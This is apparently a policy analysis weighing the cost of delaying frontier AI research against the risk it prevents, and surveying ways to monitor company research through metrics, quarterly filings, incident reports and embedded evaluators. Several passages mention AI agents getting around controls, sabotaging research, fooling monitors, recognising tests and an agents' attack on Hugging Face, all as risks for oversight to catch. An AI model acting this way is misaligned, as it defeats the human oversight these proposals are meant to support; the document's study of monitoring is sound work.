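| New drugs | Private companies do most of the development, at great expense | Officials assess one product for particular uses, and the law mainly controls its sale |
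| French labour rules | A numerical threshold decides who has extra duties | The firms were small, and the rules did not concern research |
| EU data protection | The law covers software companies | The study counted apps on sale, not discoveries |
| University paperwork | Several authorities impose overlapping duties | Much of the work is accounting for public money |

Regulation of recombinant DNA research is the closest match for rules on AI research before release, and drug approval is the closest for rules on release. Both suggest that a poorly run permission system could delay AI research by years. Neither is good evidence that a duty to report would do the same, because both systems could make researchers or companies wait for approval.

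Caution may also have greater drawbacks for AI than it had for recombinant DNA research. Biologists could run a postponed experiment a few years later and lose little except time, while an AI company that waited alone might lose its position to a rival. AI research also changes faster. NIH took 30 months to replace its first guidelines. If Anthropic kept finishing models as fast as it finished its three unreleased ones in 2026, it would finish more than 20 in that time.

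## How should the cost of delay be weighed against the risk?

The delays that oversight has caused in other fields have to be weighed against the harm it prevented. A three-year delay would be easy to justify for a rule that prevented a catastrophe, but not for one that prevented nothing. Nobody can observe the disasters that a rule prevents, so people who agree about the delay can still disagree about the rule.

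### The break-even point

Oversight is worth its cost when:

Δp × L > B × t

Δp is how much oversight reduces the probability of a disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, B is the yearly benefit of the research, and t is the delay in years.

Suppose the research is worth 100 a year and a disaster would cost 5,000, or 50 years of benefits.

- A three-month delay costs 100 × 0.25 = 25, so oversight has to reduce the probability of disaster by 25 ÷ 5,000 = 0.5 percentage points.
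- A three-year delay costs 300, so the reduction has to be 300 ÷ 5,000 = 6 percentage points.

If the probability starts at 10%, the short delay has to lower it to 9.5% and the long one to 4%. A reporting duty that delayed nothing and cost 1 to administer would have to lower it by only 0.02 percentage points.

These figures assume that the covered companies cause all of the risk. If developers outside the rule's reach cause half of it, the rule must remove twice as large a share of the covered companies' risk. The table shows the share it must remove, starting from a total probability of 10%.

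| Delay | Overseen companies cause all the risk | Overseen companies cause half the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 5% | 10% |
| Three years | 60% | 120% |

In the last case, a rule that causes a three-year delay would have to remove 120% of the risk to be worthwhile, which is impossible. A rule can also move risk elsewhere. If it removes 2 points of risk from the companies it covers, but a less careful rival gains ground and adds 1.5, the net reduction is 0.5 points, which only just justifies a three-month delay.

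The cost of delay was calculated as if all the benefits had to wait. A rule that delayed a tenth of the research would lose about a tenth as much, and people could keep using existing models in the meantime. The result depends even more on the size of the loss from human extinction. Someone who counts all future generations among the victims might put that loss at 50,000 or far higher. At 50,000, a three-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just 0.6 percentage points.

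### Adopting a technology while learning about it

The formula treats the risk as fixed, but people may learn more about it while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their model has these assumptions:

1. Every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.
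2. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will eventually reveal it.
3. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster.
4. Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

In a numerical example, the initial probability of a hidden danger is 20%, and if the danger is real, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of a hidden danger falls to about 8%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back.

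The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because the technology also does more damage in a disaster and because, when future benefits are very large, a short wait loses only a small part of them. This does not apply to every sector at every date. In the same example, the safest sectors should start using the faster-growing technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one. The most dangerous sectors should wait longer. Where the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

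In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax set separately for each sector would correct the order, while a single tax on all uses of AI would not. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses might also correct it. For either policy, officials would need to know roughly how much harm each sector could suffer.

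The fourth assumption is the most open to challenge. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 in each period. Trying it in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4). If the trial reveals whether the technology is harmful, society can continue only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average in the second period. The total expected gain is 0.5, so society should try the technology despite the expected loss in the first period.

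If society cannot stop, in the bad case it also suffers a net loss of 3 in the second period. This lowers the expected payoff by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and turns the gain into a loss of 0.4. Gans accepts that irreversibility brings back a reason for caution.

Some AI decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Both economic models also concern the use of a technology, not the research behind it. They apply best to internal deployment, where a company learns about a model's dangers by using it. Society learns about those dangers only if the company shares what it finds, so even someone who agrees with Gans has a reason to want incident reports.

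### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He stresses that he made up the risk figure.

In his simple model, society should keep using AI as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

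Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 each per year, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. With 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk, growth divided by risk is 10. Society should go ahead because 6 is below 10. People value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop once that multiple reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5, and society should not start.

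How soon society should stop running the AI depends on risk aversion (γ), which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, without limit. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

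Jones also considers a single gamble that society either takes or refuses. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept for different rewards. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
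| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because the benefit of extra years doesn't level off the way the benefit of extra money does. A very rich person gets little from another million dollars but a great deal from another century of life. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. If AI also lengthens lives, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk, to above 90% in Jones's example, because all those generations would live longer too.

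These results are a serious argument against long delays, since people who die while waiting for a cure cannot be saved later. But the table compares taking the gamble now with never taking it, and oversight usually offers a third choice of taking it later at lower risk. On Jones's figures, halving the death rate saves 0.5% of the population each year, so about 1.5% would die because of a three-year wait. If the wait reduced the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. A 2025 correction to Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that extends the model to include pauses, reports that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

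Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would reject that, because extinction also ends everything people might have gone on to do, and rejecting it lowers the acceptable risk. The model also implies that poor people have reason to accept more risk than rich people do, because they gain more from extra consumption. This matters for who should decide, since a company's leaders, who are mostly rich but stand to profit, represent neither group well.

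### Would the United States lose its lead?

The most influential American argument against oversight is that it would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, puts the American lead at only six to nine months and says that overregulation could erase it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In terms of the break-even formula, he thinks rules would slow the careful companies and leave the rest of the risk in place or make it worse.

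Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, makes the fullest case for this view. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US energy official, starts by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find enrichment plants and count uranium, but a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Countries could therefore cheat on an agreement, and they would want to because AI brings military power. Voters would not support restraint for long, because it would mean giving up better medicine and higher incomes. Koonin concludes that slowing Western developers without slowing others is "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution."

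This argument is weakest where Koonin claims that advanced AI is easy to build in secret. He writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough. That may be true of a modest model, but a frontier training run is hard to hide from the firms that rent out the processors. He also argues that a laboratory, unlike a bank, could move abroad to escape supervision. A frontier developer would find that difficult because it would have to move its data centres, chips and staff.

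A stronger reply is that a delay might hardly change the American lead over China, because Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power. Chinese developers make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and by adopting methods that Americans have already tested. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it.

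ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. The estimates are uncertain, and the figure of six or seven months probably understates the lead. It is based on public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies usually release theirs quickly. The argument would weaken if American companies stopped Chinese companies from copying their models. Without copying, China would progress more slowly, but it would also have less reason to slow down when the Americans did. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that new protections have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90–99%.

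Koonin would still require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them confidentially to a government body. His argument is therefore a strong objection to long delays by one country alone, but hardly an objection to reporting.

Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook* reports David Sacks's view that developers are responsible for the safety of their products, that they will be liable if something goes wrong, and that no new regulation is needed. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when the heads of AI companies called for help in slowing down, he replied that they did not need Washington's permission. His challenge is fair, because a company that believes its own warnings can stop. But a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, and rivals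 that agree to stop look like a cartel. Liability also cannot cover harm greater than the company's value.

### The case for preparing to slow down

Some supporters of pacing (deliberately controlling the speed of frontier research) do not want to slow it now. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, identify three claims in the employees' letter of July 2026: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would be dangerous, and the ability to slow down would reduce the danger. They think these claims are plausible enough to justify preparing, but not yet to justify a slowdown.

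Their evidence for the first claim includes METR's forecast, from a simple model, that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

Fist and Khan also argue that pacing need not slow innovation as a whole. A company that used less computing power to automate its own research could use more of it to develop medicines, repair software or make models safer. If so, B × t could be much smaller than the length of the pause suggests. A government that prepares nothing may also act badly in a panic. They give the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back useful applications along with dangerous research.

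Critics can answer that the automation may not be close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. This is good evidence against full automation in mid-2026, but not against acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed while AI was still mostly assisting people.

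The reallocation argument is also less certain than it sounds. Someone who is excellent at automating AI research may be only average at developing medicines, and a company told to stop its most profitable work may spend less on research altogether. Powers a government acquires as a precaution may also be hard to take back. Fist and Khan suggest setting concrete thresholds for a slowdown, which might let people with different forecasts compromise. People who expect automation to level off could easily accept a high threshold because they do not think companies will reach it.

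### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. They reject a choice between stopping AI and leaving society to cope with it, and want governments to reform institutions and invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, better protection for hospitals' computers would help against any attacker, whichever company or country built the AI.

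In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they distrust restrictions on what companies can release. If public models are only months behind the best private ones, a restriction gains a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to control open models, then ordinary customers' access, and perhaps researchers' movements between countries. One cheaper training method could still make all these controls ineffective. Resilience has no such single point of failure. Against biological attacks, for example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

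A society that is better prepared for disaster should accept less delay, because resilience reduces the loss without delaying research. If better defences halved the loss from 5,000 to 2,500, a three-month delay would have to cut the probability of disaster by one percentage point, instead of half a point, to break even.

But a society that has not prepared cannot count on these savings. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little and is not known for competence at this kind of work. Mengesha (2026) thinks the neglect is structural, because everyone shares the benefits of resilience while a few organisations bear the costs. The same problem leads companies to underinvest in public safety tests. Some harms, such as deaths in an engineered pandemic, also could not be reversed.

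Defences also take time to build. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself. Fist and Khan also want investment in resilience, so the disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. The two sides differ on whether a slowdown would provide enough time to justify the power a government would need to enforce it.

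### When governments fail

Market failure is a reason for a government to act only if the government would do better. Officials, like companies, do not bear all the consequences of their decisions. An official who approves a dangerous model may lose her job, but nobody will blame her if delaying a model makes a medicine arrive three years late, so she has reason to delay too much. She has reason to approve models too quickly if her superiors care mainly about beating China.

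Suppose a rule would reduce the probability of disaster by one point if it worked, and would delay research by three months. With the earlier numbers, its benefit is 50 and its cost is 25. If officials apply it well only half the time, the expected benefit falls to 25 and the rule breaks even. If there is also a 10% chance that they abuse it and cause a loss of 200, the rule leaves society 20 worse off on average.

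A rule can fail through regulatory capture, for example when the largest companies help to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Bolt reports that Sacks has alleged regulatory capture and fears a duopoly. Rules can favour large firms even if nobody intends it, because compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Exempting small developers reduces this problem but leaves any risk they create unregulated. Capture can also work in the other direction, as a company that wants no rules may lobby just as hard as one that wants to write them.

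Officials can also use safety powers against companies they dislike. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. Whoever is right about the law, a company that needs the same government to approve its models would think carefully before criticising it.

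Safety testing is open to the same abuse. An agency could pass a favoured company and fail a critic, and outsiders could not tell unless it published its criteria and results. CAISI, the federal testing centre, no longer publishes its findings, and the review process that the White House agreed with companies in August is also private. According to Mint, President Trump has said the country needs no new AI rules, only a strong president. That should reassure people worried about arbitrary power less than a published law would, because a president can order a company to withdraw a model without explaining why, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed.

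Public agencies' lack of expertise makes these failures worse. Companies can pay experts far more than a public testing centre can, and their staff see the newest models first. An agency without its own experts has to borrow the companies' staff, accept their explanations or rely on paperwork. Koonin warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies produce the required documents and nobody learns anything from them.

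Governments have also misjudged new technologies badly. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption mainly as a tool for criminals, restricted its export and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses this history as a warning about AI. The comparison is limited because encryption mostly protects people, while an AI model can be used to attack as well as defend, but officials in the 1990s were just as sure of the danger.

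Some kinds of oversight are more vulnerable to these failures than others. An official who can refuse permission for a training run can favour a friend or punish a critic with a single decision, and the company may lose months before a court hears its appeal. Officials who only receive reports have much less power to abuse, though they can still leak a secret or ignore a warning.

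## How could company research be monitored?

Monitoring company research would require information that officials mostly do not collect under existing rules, such as how much of the work AI does and how closely people check it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observed that the public was mostly trusting developers to make the automation of AI research go well. But it argued against binding safety standards at that point, on the grounds that policymakers probably could not design good ones. Officials can collect information about the research without designing such standards first.

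### What officials would want to know

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, sorts the useful information into five categories:

- how AI improves in general, such as how much extra computing power adds to a model's abilities
- how well AI performs the tasks that make up AI research
- how far each company has automated its research, how it divides its computing power, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones
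- how the company manages the risks of automation, and what accidents it has had
- the documents that describe how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec

American law requires companies to publish very little in the first three categories. IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and would have Congress require public disclosure only in the last two categories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, go further and ask policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reports to governments and auditors. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They note that the figures companies now volunteer are incomplete and uneven. A voluntary system also lets a company stop publishing when its figures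 become alarming, which is when outsiders most need them.

Better figures could also help settle how fast automated research would go. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Once AI does all the research, progress slows down if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace if *r* is 1, and speeds up if *r* is above 1. Central estimates from past data range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. These estimates are very uncertain, and to improve them analysts need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

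### Metrics for automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The table groups them by how a company would get the figures.

| Source of the figures | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misbehaviour; computing power needed to reach a fixed score |
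| Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much it helps them; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; faults in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI undermines research |
| Company accounts and policies | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

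They consider four of these the most promising for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI undermines research, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

Computing's share of research spending should rise as machines replace people. If a company spends $5 billion on research computing and $2 billion on researchers, the share is 71%. If it later spends $12 billion on computing and still spends $2 billion on researchers, the share is 86%. But the share would rise just as much if the company kept its working methods and trained larger models, so officials would need to know how the company used the computing power to tell automation from growth.

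Test scores are easier to collect, but companies may leave out weak results, and models soon score too high for the tests to measure further progress. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached the top of the scale on all of Anthropic's hacking tests. Tests for misbehaviour may miss some of it, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A company can also test its monitoring by instructing a model to sabotage research and counting how often the attempt is caught, but this doesn't show whether the model would sabotage research without the instruction.

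Because every metric has gaps like these, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. Greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions may be harmless on its own, but it would be much more worrying if faults in AI-generated work were also becoming more common.

### Disclosing internal deployments

Companies could also report on each important internal model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues would include any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. If the definition covered only unreleased models, a company could stop reporting on a model once it went on sale, even if the company still used it internally for the same research.

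The company would answer questions such as these:

- How much of the computing power for running models internally goes to these privileged models?
- Do they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training system does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors?
- What may the models not do, and roughly how many employees can use them?

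If officials learned that models worked for days without direction and that people reviewed few of their changes, they would know that an error could spread far before anyone noticed it.

Competitors might also learn from the answers that a company had begun a major training run long before it planned to release anything. News that one company had moved much more computing power into automated research could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues therefore recommend publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the most sensitive ones to regulators or auditors in confidence. To limit the work of reporting, companies could report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

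The main weakness is that the company answers the questions itself. Review by a human expert might mean an hour of careful reading or a quick glance.

### A mock quarterly filing

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sets out a design for a federal reporting system. The system would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test is based on spending, the system would include a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which California's revenue test leaves out.

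These companies would file confidential quarterly reports, modelled on those that listed companies send to US securities regulators. The reports would use figures that an auditor can check, such as the use of computing power, and the company's own estimates would only supplement them. ARI also sets conditions for meaningful human oversight, including that people can step in before AI's work becomes part of wider research and have the time and information to assess it.

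Here is a short filing from an invented company. A chip-hour is one AI processor working for one hour.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 100 million chip-hours | 120 million chip-hours |
| Share used by AI agents working on their own | 10% | 25% |
| Share used for safety research | 6% | 5% |
| Changes that agents made to training code | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of those changes that a person reviewed | 50% | 30% |
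| Incidents in which an agent got around controls | 3 | 9 |
| Staff estimate of their own productivity gain | 4 times | 6 times |

A regulator could work out the following:

- The agents' computing tripled, from 10 million chip-hours to 30 million.
- Safety research stayed at 6 million chip-hours, although its share fell.
- People reviewed 30,000 changes, up from 20,000, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 20,000 to 70,000.

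The regulator could reasonably conclude that the company was automating its research quickly and that human review was not keeping up.

Incidents tripled, but so did the amount of computing the agents used, so the rate stayed at 0.3 per million chip-hours. The increase therefore did not show that the agents were behaving worse. The company can also count only the incidents it notices, so the count might rise or fall as its monitoring gets better or worse.

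The filing also doesn't show whether research had become faster, because chip-hours and code changes measure effort rather than results. The staff estimate is weak evidence, like the polls at Anthropic. The 70,000 unreviewed changes might all be trivial, or one of them might have put a serious fault into the next model.

Examiners could learn more by reading a random sample of the unreviewed changes. If they read 200 and found no serious fault, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the 70,000 had one (by a rule of thumb, 3 ÷ 200). Up to about 1,050 changes could still be seriously faulty, so a sample this size can rule out widespread carelessness but not a single well-hidden act of sabotage.

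ARI would also require a company to report a material change in the automation of its research within four business days of discovering it. If managers discovered one on Friday 10 July 2026, the regulator would hear by Thursday 16 July instead of waiting for the quarter to end on 30 September. But a company that rarely measured its automation would discover changes late and could report them late without breaking the rule. Officials would also have to define "material", or it would cause the same disputes as the undefined word "extensively" in the state laws.

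A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure or an error it corrected in good faith. This protection would give companies less reason to hide bad news.

### Incident reports

The state laws would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two federal bills that IFP describes would require more. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover any internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Officials might then learn about a dangerous ability before it caused an accident.

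A broad reporting duty can produce more reports than anyone can read. A state office could not usefully study all of the roughly 20,000 agent actions that Anthropic's monitoring blocked in August 2026, but it might be able to study the roughly 200 high-priority cases that go to the company's human reviewers each month.

In a Carnegie Endowment report advising California on carrying out SB 53, Singer and colleagues count this sorting of incidents among the state's most important early decisions, along with which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks must be. They expect these decisions to shape California's approach for years. They also think the state needs to get enough information about serious incidents, increase the number of people who can test companies' claims, and prepare for the full automation of AI research.

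### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what their company does not disclose. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California's SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, insider tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Yet the law protects only employees whose job involves critical safety incidents.

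The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would better protect people who report AI security flaws, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. In ARI's blueprint, a tip could also lead the government to examine the company.

Automation may make tips from employees rarer. If AI agents do most of the research, fewer employees will know enough about it to report a problem. Legal protection also cannot guarantee that another employer will hire someone who has reported one.

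### Tracking computing clusters

Officials could check a developer's figures against the records of chip makers and data-centre operators. The company in the mock filing reported 120 million chip-hours. If operators had recorded 150 million, officials would know to ask about the other 30 million. There might be a good explanation, such as computing that the company used to serve customers.

This check works less well for a company such as Google, which owns data centres and would supply both sets of records. It is also better at showing how much computing a company uses than what the computing is for. A large training run is easy to detect, but automated research may consist of many small experiments in several places. Agents doing research can also look much like agents working for customers when viewed from outside the company.

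IFP recommends that the US government track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres used for automated research, with plans for operators and developers to pause particular jobs in an emergency.

A company may also lose track of how its own computing power is used. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have tools to detect AI agents misusing computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission. A company that cannot detect such misuse cannot file accurate reports.

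### Examiners inside companies

An examiner who works inside a company can find out what its figures mean. American officials already do this in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at power stations, and the Federal Reserve has standing teams that supervise the largest banks. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring auditors to work inside certain AI companies, or to test models before the companies use them internally.

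*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators could work continuously inside a company. They would have the same access as employees who assess risks, including access to internal systems, documents and staff. If the company refused a request, it would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to the government.

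Evaluators on site can ask follow-up questions, compare what managers tell them with what they observe, and notice problems that nobody thought to include in a filing. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was more restricted. Its three researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

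The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says these agreements meet its commitments under the September accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

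Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will spend four months at the company examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms are much better than a general right to redact, but OpenAI still controls some of the evidence.

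#### How much access do examiners need?

More access helps with some audit questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of a model's internals each auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had.

- To measure whether simple models treated two groups differently, more questions and computing power helped more than access to the models' internal workings.
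- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, internal access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, access to a single internal layer was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly.

A company that wants to protect its model's internals could therefore sometimes offer auditors more data or computing power instead. That would be a poor substitute when the auditors need to know whether the company is giving them honest evidence. The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, and none of the three tested an audit of a whole research programme. This makes them better evidence that the best kind of access varies than of how much access an examiner at OpenAI would need.

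### Government examiners and private verifiers

Private verifiers might know the technology better than officials do, but a verifier that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but these ties give outsiders less reason to trust a favourable report.

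ARI would begin with government examiners and bring in private ones gradually, in each area of risk:

1. At first, the government examines every company itself.
2. Once enough qualified private organisations exist, the company also chooses one from a list that the government has accredited.
3. Later, a second private verifier can take over much of the government's part, but the government assigns it.

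A verifier that went easy on the company to keep its business would risk exposure, because ARI would have the regulator investigate any marked difference between its result and the assigned verifier's. The government would still conduct some examinations itself and would always decide whether a company's safety framework was good enough.

| | Government examiners | Private verifiers under ARI's plan | Current embedded evaluators |
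|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | The company chooses one, and the government may assign another | The company |
| Who pays | The government | The company, through a fund that the regulator runs | The company, donors or the evaluator |
| How they stay independent | Rotation and limits on moving to the companies | The same, plus a cap on income from any one company | Terms that they negotiate with the company |
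| Main weakness | Low pay and political pressure | Too few organisations exist | The company can restrict or end their access |

The cap on income would be hard to set because only a handful of companies do frontier research. If a verifier could get no more than 25% of its revenue from one developer and had no other business, it would need at least four developers as clients, and it would then know the secrets of four competitors. A large consultancy could easily stay under the cap because it has many other clients, but it is also more likely to sell other services to the developers.

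#### Are there enough qualified people?

There are probably not yet enough qualified organisations to monitor company research. ARI sees no healthy market for private verification today, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that the few qualified organisations might have to take staff away from testing models before release to do this work. IFP recommends raising CAISI's budget from roughly $10 million a year to at least $84 million and giving it 184 employees, some of whom would work inside the companies.

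Even that might not be enough for permanent teams. ARI lists five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. If six companies each needed a six-person team for every area, the same size as Apollo's team at OpenAI, the government would need 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 examiners. That is almost as many employees as IFP recommends for all of CAISI. Teams could share work across areas, but they would also need time to write reports and check earlier findings.

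The companies compete for the same people. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives companies' risk summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an examiner who hopes to work for a company may be reluctant to criticise it. US law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised until one year after they leave their agency. A similar rule for AI would protect examiners' independence, but it might discourage some of the best candidates.

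### Trade secrets and leaks

An evaluator inside a company may overhear plans or see systems unrelated to the examination, and this knowledge could help a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest the precautions that other industries use: company laptops, supervised rooms, checks on anything evaluators take away, and a waiting period before they can join a rival. They point out that evaluators bound by these rules could in some respects be less of a risk than the company's own researchers, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. Working on site is also safer than remote access, because nobody has to send passwords or model data over the internet.

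If a regulator collected filings from every frontier company, a spy could get all of them in one place. Officials could reduce this risk by collecting totals and leaving the underlying records with the companies, where examiners could consult them. ARI would exempt trade secrets in the filings from public records requests and publish summaries only of the section on safety, evaluation and oversight.

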